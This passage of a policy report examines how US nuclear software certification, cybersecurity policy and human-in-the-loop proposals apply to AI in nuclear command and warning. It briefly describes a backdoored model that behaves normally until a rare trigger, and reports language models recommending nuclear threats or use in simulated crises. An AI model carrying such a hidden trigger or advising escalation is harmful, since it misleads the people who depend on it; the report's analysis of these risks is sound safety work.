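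3. The nuclear weapons branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides how much checking each component needs. Nuclear critical software gets the most demanding review, a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, as does any software that shares its memory. Software that carries targeting data within a missile or aircraft gets a lighter independent review. Small changes elsewhere may need only a repeat of earlier tests.
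4. For both kinds of independent review, an outside organisation turns the safety rules into specific things to check. The Safety Center approves its plan.
5. The reviewers read the source code and run the software on hardware equivalent to the real system. In a cross-check analysis they also look for sabotage, and for anything the software could do beyond its authorised functions.
6. They rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the developer's version, bit for bit.
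7. The Safety Center judges whether any remaining faults affect safety, and certifies the release as a whole. Only the certified version can go into service.

The reviewers must be independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work, and cannot belong to the same company. They do not tell the developers how they test. A developer cannot hire a former reviewer to work on the same software for at least three years. If reviewers find signs of sabotage, they report directly to the Safety Center. Neither the ethical principle of reliability nor the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 require anything this specific.

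The manual also forbids "continuous delivery" of nuclear critical software, meaning frequent updates that go into service after the developer's own automated tests. Other software in a weapon system may use this method if it cannot affect the critical parts. Such software can receive status reports from nuclear critical software but cannot send back data or commands. This barrier is useful now that the Pentagon wants to adopt new AI models quickly. For example, a frequently updated model could help predict when a missile needs maintenance, but it could not send anything to the launch software.

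An office that cannot meet a surety requirement can ask for a deviation. It is unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive tests extends to nuclear surety.

The Air Force is revising the manual. Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts from the Air Force, the wider government and industry met for three days to rewrite it. A photo caption in the Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the work to June 2025 and says the Air Force expected to publish the new version later that year. The old text was still the posted version more than a year later. It does not mention AI or machine learning, so a new edition would be a natural place to cover them.

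### Whether a learned model could pass

Certification compares what the code does with what engineers meant it to do. In ordinary software, a programmer writes instructions for each case. Developers of a learned model instead train it on examples, which adjusts a large set of numbers called weights until the results are good enough. The program that runs the model may be short and clear, but most of the behaviour comes from the weights, which nobody can read the way they read code.

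A developer might argue that the weights are only data and need no review. That probably fails, because the Department of the Air Force counts parameters and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates. Some of the manual's demands would still be easy to meet:

| Demand | Could a learned model meet it? |
|---|---|
| An approved language, such as C or Ada, and a fixed layout in memory | Yes, for the program that runs a small model |
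| No changes to its own instructions, and only certified versions in service | Yes if the weights are frozen; no if it keeps learning |
| The same steps every time | Yes, if it makes no random choices |
| A delivered version identical to the one reviewers checked | Yes for comparing files, but recreating the weights by retraining is difficult |
| No unused code | Yes, but this would prove very little |
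| Source code that reviewers can easily audit | Yes for the program, no for the weights |
| Safety requirements traced down to the smallest unit of code | Probably not, because no particular weight carries out a particular requirement |
| Authorised functions "and nothing else" | Not for a large model, with current methods |

Passing some of these rules is less reassuring than it seems. The manual's determinism rules exclude random behaviour, but they don't exclude surprising behaviour. A frozen model can give the same answer every time it sees the same data and still give a bad answer to data it has never seen.

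The test for unused code has a similar problem. Reviewers prefer to check that their tests run every statement in a program. In ordinary software, this forces them to try unusual cases, because different cases use different parts of the code. A simple neural network does the same arithmetic on every input, so one test might run every statement and leave almost all of the network's behaviour untested.

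The hardest requirement is to show that the software does nothing beyond its authorised functions. Reviewers have to assume that someone may have sabotaged it. A saboteur could train a model to behave normally until it receives a rare pattern of data, and reading the program that runs the model would not reveal this. Reviewers might rule out such behaviour in a very small model by checking every possible input, but they could not do this for a large one.

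Other rules make large language models harder to use. Nuclear software can include commercial or open-source code only if reviewers can examine the source, which the owner of a proprietary model may not allow. The manual also bars general-purpose computers from any component that can affect a Critical Signal, and large models usually run on servers.

Developers could still use a model near the weapon if simpler software controlled what the model could do. The manual describes a similar design for unreliable software, in which a small device's only job is to deactivate the weapon's critical functions if the main processor stops sending a regular message. Reviewers can check such a device thoroughly even if the main software is complicated. A model that advised a human operator and had no connection to the launch controls would be even easier to accept.

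### Applying the rules to the four uses

Software that launched an Air Force missile with no human action would violate the manual's most basic requirement, whether it used a learned model or fixed rules. It could not go into service without a deviation.

The manual offers less protection if software makes the decision to launch and human crews turn the keys. The crews' actions would count as human intent, so the launch equipment might pass every review.

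Authentication should stop a false order, but the public rules on it are limited. The Department of the Air Force manual covers software that handles data used to authorise a weapon, such as an unlock code, but software that the National Security Agency (NSA) produces and certifies for its own codes and equipment generally does not need Air Force certification. Secret rules cover much of the rest.

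The manual may or may not cover the network-defence tool. If the tool could block a command to make a weapon safe, it would be nuclear critical and need the full cross-check analysis. Being able to block a launch signal would not by itself make it nuclear critical, because the manual treats a failed launch as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. A tool that protected a weapon system on its own would need a stricter review than one that worked with a person, unless the NSA or another approved agency had already certified it. But most NC3 networks are far from any weapon, and the manual probably wouldn't cover a tool that defended only those networks.

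The manual normally wouldn't cover the tool that ranks strike options either. It exempts mission-planning software for aircraft because a person later enters the target into the weapon system, and that act supplies the human intent. The same reasoning would exempt a planning tool at STRATCOM. Requiring someone to enter the coordinates helps prevent accidental targeting, but it doesn't show that the person had any independent reason to choose that target. If the tool sent targets directly to a missile, the exemption would no longer make sense and the manual would probably apply.

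The missile-warning classifier is the furthest from being covered by these rules because it does not arm, launch or target anything. The manual binds the Space Force, which operates the warning satellites, until that service issues its own guidance, but the classifier's function still puts it out of scope. It would come into scope if it sent data directly to launch software, but in the existing process officers and the President stand between the two. That safeguard is also why the nuclear software rules do not require a review of the classifier.

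Parts of the certification process would suit warning software well. The Pentagon could require independent reviewers, a search for sabotage and a ban on uncertified updates without having to decide whether anyone can audit a model's weights.

### What NSPM-12 adds for NC3 networks

The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), or NSPM-12, covers the networks that the surety rules mostly leave out. This newer presidential memorandum is dated June 12, but the White House seems to have published it only in July. It does not mention nuclear command, but it applies to NC3, as do other rules for national security systems.

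This memorandum re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, whose cybersecurity directives agencies must obey. If a system is under threat, the committee can order the agency that runs it to take any lawful action to protect it. The director of the NSA can do the same in an emergency. National security systems must generally meet security standards at least as strong as those for ordinary government computers.

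Agencies also have to list their national security systems every year and report serious security incidents. The new reporting rules come in three stages of 60 days each, so agencies could take until about December 9, 2026, to update their procedures.

This should help the network-defence tool most, since it gives the people who run NC3 networks common standards and warnings about new threats. It could also protect the other three uses from hackers trying to alter a model or its data. But an emergency directive to disconnect a compromised machine could cut a vital link during a crisis, which is the same danger the tool itself creates. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring that its implementation not impede military activities.

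NSPM-12 sets no rules for AI. A perfectly secure classifier could still raise a false alarm, which would be a cybersecurity incident only if someone had tampered with the software. The inventories would not reveal much about AI either, because they have to include the number of systems an agency runs but not whether any of them uses a learned model.

### The secret rules

The most relevant rules for NC3 are classified. In the 2024 instruction, the Department of Defense refers to six classified documents:

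- Presidential Policy Directive 35, on nuclear command and control, safety and security (2015)
- Directive S-5210.81, on the same subjects (2017)
- Instruction S-3150.07, on controlling the use of nuclear weapons (2010, later amended)
- Instruction S-5200.16, on minimum security standards for nuclear command and control communications (2019)
- Instruction S-5210.82, on protecting the equipment that handles nuclear weapon codes (2006, later amended)
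- Manual S-5210.41, on nuclear weapon security (2022)

The titles suggest that the Pentagon has detailed rules for authentication and for the communications that carry launch orders, so the limited public text is not evidence that these steps are poorly protected. None of the titles mentions missile warning or advice for the President, but the two documents on command and control could easily cover both.

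Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these documents requires a person to confirm a warning, sets a limit on false alarms, or allows a machine-learning model in the process. They also cannot tell whether officials have granted deviations. Most of the documents are older than the large language models the Pentagon now uses, so they may not deal well with AI. But a rule that a named officer must confirm every warning would work just as well if it dated from 2006.

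## Whether keeping a human in the loop is enough

Most people who study AI in nuclear command agree that a machine should never order a launch, but they disagree about how AI should be used in the steps before the order. Software could filter the sensor reports that reach the NORAD commander, summarise a crisis, and rank one strike option first, and the President would still make the decision. Some analysts think his authority is the safeguard that matters most. Others think it may be little protection if he depends on what the software shows him, and some want to ban AI from particular jobs.

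### Launch authority as the essential line

Chris McGuire wants AI in early warning but not in the decision to launch. He told ChinaTalk that he suggested this limit in mid-2021, while working at the White House, and that Pentagon staff found the idea odd and asked why anyone would use AI for nuclear decisions. By his account, the commitment made it into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more important things to argue about.

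The main argument for using AI in warning systems is that it could give leaders longer to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that AI could do this by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and other data. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, also expected AI to improve warning and to help nuclear forces survive a first strike. A President who trusts his warning system and knows that his forces will survive has less reason to launch early.

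A limit on launch authority is also easy to state and hard to object to, which helps in diplomacy. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, considered it a win that the American and Chinese accounts of the 2024 Biden–Xi meeting contained the same sentence about such a limit, though he would not call it an agreement. He is more cautious than McGuire about what the sentence achieves. Putting the limit into practice would require each country to understand how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret.

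### Control over a filtered picture

Depp and Scharre support AI in early warning but argue that having a human in the loop will not ensure good decisions. They ask whether an officer should be allowed to hand the President an algorithm's recommendation to launch, or must first understand the data and form a judgement. They also ask whether officers should see the raw data or only the software's conclusion.

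The wording of an AI system's output could affect how the human in the loop responds. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects missiles being fuelled. If it labels the activity "fueling", an analyst might look for more information. If it uses "preparing to launch", the label already contains a conclusion that may be wrong.

Russia's Perimeter system, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, is a more extreme example. According to accounts Depp and Scharre cite, once someone activates the system, it checks for signs of a nuclear attack and waits for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior duty officer. A person still acts before the launch, but that officer would presumably know little beyond what the system reported.

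Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI outside NC3 could shape nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. He was concerned about AI in intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons. For example, an image-recognition model might mistake maintenance trucks at a missile base for launch preparations. A language model might then include the error in a summary that a STRATCOM planner relies on. The President would receive inaccurate information even if no NC3 system contained AI.

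In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he considered indirect use almost certain. Six months later, the head of STRATCOM told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for analysing large streams of data. STRATCOM also has non-nuclear duties, so this does not show that AI assesses missile warnings, but it makes Shanahan's concern less hypothetical.

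Su and colleagues at SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, want governments to specify how much control people must have, rather than just call for a "human in the loop." They point out that people can trust software too little as well as too much. An officer who ignored a correct warning because an earlier one was false would be in control but badly informed.

### Bans on particular jobs

Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, proposed different limits in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Under his proposal, AI-assisted software would not select targets for nuclear war plans or do "adaptive nuclear targeting", which means choosing new targets after a nuclear war has begun. Warning algorithms could continue to operate, but with no physical connection to launch authority.

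Under these rules, the missile-warning classifier would be legal, but a tool that assembled strike options by choosing targets would not. The rules are less clear on whether a tool could rank options that people had already written. Kimball would probably object to such a tool too. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), a September editorial, warned that an algorithm might give commanders under pressure menus of options that left out more creative solutions.

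Other proposals are narrower or vaguer. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends against using AI for automated retaliatory launch. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, without defining "reckless".

### An experiment on automated advice

The dispute depends partly on how readily people defer to software. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the same official who led the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09.)

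Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

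People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which an adviser made a suggestion. This figure seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they probably switched more often when it disagreed. They were slightly more likely to switch in harder rounds. People followed human advisers more often than AI advisers when the adviser was well tested, but followed AI advisers more often when the adviser was still in testing.

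Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched answers after an AI suggestion 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge might make officers overconfident, which is a reason to doubt that a short training course would cure automation bias. But the researchers compared different people and did not train anyone, so the result does not show what a course would do.

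Switching to follow advice is also not the same as automation bias, because following good advice is sensible. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about trained nuclear staff. Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that junior military personnel would do, partly so that they could reasonably study the public. They contrasted it with decisions by senior White House officials. A NORAD commander has years of experience, colleagues to consult and other data, and knows that a mistake could kill millions. These things might make the commander more sceptical of a classifier, but years of watching it give correct answers might have the opposite effect.

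There is some evidence that training is not enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre note that people were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the automated system they were operating.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models could advise the people who write or rank strike options, so their recommendations also matter. The most recent large study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. They varied which country the model advised and, in the crisis scenarios, whether the text described a threat to the country's survival and suggested a nuclear strike.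 They ran every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The main results were:

- Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.
- Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model.
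- All five runs agreed on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.
- The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States.
- Adding the threat to survival and the suggestion of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models. The effect on the others was not significant.

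The inconsistency is the most relevant finding for the ranking tool. If STRATCOM asked the same question twice, the tool might recommend a nuclear threat the first time and restraint the second. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, which engineers could reduce. But a consistent tool is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

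The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Jensen and colleagues do not call them bias, because a model may be reflecting differences in the countries' nuclear strategies.

A simulation with several rounds gave less reassuring results. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states in a nuclear crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the norm against nuclear use did not restrain the models, and a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side back down. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. The format may explain the difference, since a single question gives a model no opponent to react to.

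Neither study shows that a language model would be more aggressive than an officer. Jensen and colleagues tested models on nuclear decisions but had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed options left out steps such as consulting allies or sending a private message. They also tested the models without the documents, tools and instructions that a military system would have. Above all, they did not test whether anyone would follow the models' advice. Horowitz and Kahn studied people, but not nuclear decisions. There is still no good public evidence on how trained warning crews behave when AI helps them.

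### What an alarm is worth

Simple arithmetic can fill part of the gap. The earlier example on testing used invented figures because no reliable public false-alarm rate exists for such a classifier. It assumed that the classifier raises a false alarm about once a decade (one in every 10,000 harmless events), that a real attack occurs once a century (one in every 100,000 events), and that the classifier always detects a real attack.

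The chance that an alarm is real is the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

(1/100,000) ÷ (1/100,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 9%

Now suppose an officer must confirm each alarm before it reaches the President. The value of this check depends on what the officer can see:

| What the officer uses | Confirms a real attack | Confirms a false alarm | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
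| Only the classifier's result | 99% | 95% | 9% |
| Radar, with software that repeats half of the classifier's errors | 99% | About 50% | 16% |
| Radar, with separate software that rarely makes the same errors | 99% | 1% | 91% |

A human is in the loop in all three cases. In the first, the officer has nothing to go on but the classifier and almost always agrees with it, so the check achieves very little. In the last, the officer also has independent evidence, which reduces the false alarms that reach the President from about one every ten years to one every thousand years.

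Partial independence is also much less useful than it sounds. In the middle case, the radar exposes nearly half of the false alarms, but an alarm it confirms is still probably false. The two programs could be only partly independent if one company trained both on the same flawed simulations.

Depp and Scharre describe a real case of an independent check. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a malfunction because a real attack would probably involve more missiles and the ground radars had detected none. He would have had much less reason to doubt the warning if the system's display had been his only source.

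The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If a severe crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, the same alarm, with no check, would have a 91% chance of being real. A commander should take the crisis into account, but may be relying on other software to judge how severe it is. If a faulty intelligence tool wrongly persuaded the commander that an attack was 100 times more likely, an alarm with a 9% chance of being real would seem to have a 91% chance. This strongly supports Shanahan's concern about AI outside NC3.

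McGuire may still be right that AI would greatly improve early warning, since a classifier with fewer false alarms would raise all of these figures. But keeping the launch decision with the President does not make a false alarm less convincing. A useful rule on human control would have to specify what evidence the person checks. *AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 feature in the Arms Control Association's journal, calls for international agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several proposals exist for what those safeguards could be.

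### Limits by function

Kimball's bans are one way to make the principle specific. Su and colleagues suggest a broader two-stage process. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control of nuclear decisions, then identify the systems where AI worries them most and agree on limits for each.

Engineers can understand bans on specific functions, but the boundaries are hard to draw. Software that estimates which enemy silos are empty does not select targets, yet it would strongly influence the planners who do. A ban on all software that influences planners would also remove useful tools, such as one that warns them that an option would kill more civilians than they expected.

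Other countries could not easily check compliance. Su and colleagues point out that AI may not change a weapon's physical appearance, and that verification would require more access than nuclear-armed states will give. The United States could still adopt limits for itself and inspect its own systems.

The United States would give up little by physically separating warning software from launch authority, but doing so would also change little, because warnings already go through officers and the President before any launch.

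### Independent sensors and software

The United States already tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should likewise use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. This proposal follows most directly from the arithmetic, because it protects the independence that makes a human check worthwhile.

True independence would be hard to achieve. Real missile launches are rare, so two contractors might train their models on much the same data. Buying and maintaining two systems would also cost more. If both had to report an attack before the President received a warning, they would miss more real attacks than either would alone. Officers could reduce that risk by reporting a disagreement to the President instead of suppressing the alarm.

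The most serious objection is time, because the President might have to decide before the radars have provided any data.

### Protected decision time

Nikita Gryazin argues in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that governments should restore time for nuclear decisions. He recommends reliable hotlines, advance notice of military exercises, and de-alerting, which means keeping weapons at lower readiness so that a launch takes longer. The Rome Declaration calls on governments to abandon plans to launch as soon as they receive a warning.

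Opponents can reply that an enemy might destroy de-alerted missiles before crews could launch them. In a crisis, both sides might also rush to restore their forces to full readiness, and each might mistake the other's rush for preparation to attack. The first objection is weaker for the United States, which says its forces could survive a first strike.

A rule that is easier to implement would require officers to use any time AI saves to check its warnings. If a classifier detected a launch two minutes sooner, officers would spend those minutes on the raw data and other sensors. The Pentagon could require this of its own staff, but it could not require a President to wait.

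### Disclosure

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Gryazin similarly argues that decision-makers should, at a minimum, know when AI produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

Labeling reports that AI contributed to would be easy but might not help much. If AI contributed to nearly every report, the label would soon mean nothing. People may also respond badly to it, since participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment followed an AI more readily than a human when both were still in testing. Showing which reports rely on the same sensor or model would be more useful, so that the President does not mistake one source for three. Analysts would have to trace these shared sources before a crisis, because they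 would not have time during one.

### Testing people and software together

Su and colleagues recommend national standards for testing AI that could affect nuclear decisions, including simulated attacks on it. Gryazin wants governments to review their safeguards repeatedly as the technology changes. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing language models by asking each question several times, shuffling the options and varying the country in the question.

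These tests mostly examine software, but the dispute is also about the officers who use it. STRATCOM and NORAD could run exercises that give real warning crews false alarms, with and without a classifier, and count how often the crews reject them. The results would replace the least certain number in the example above, the 95% chance that an officer with no other evidence confirms a false alarm.

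However, crews in an exercise know the missiles are not real, and they may behave differently when frightened. Shanahan thinks exercises are crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can capture all of NC3 in a real crisis.

Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports from nuclear-armed states on their use of AI, but the results could show an enemy how to fool a warning crew, so the Pentagon would have good reason to keep the details classified. It could still give them to cleared auditors and congressional committees, who could judge whether the officers in the loop catch the software's mistakes.
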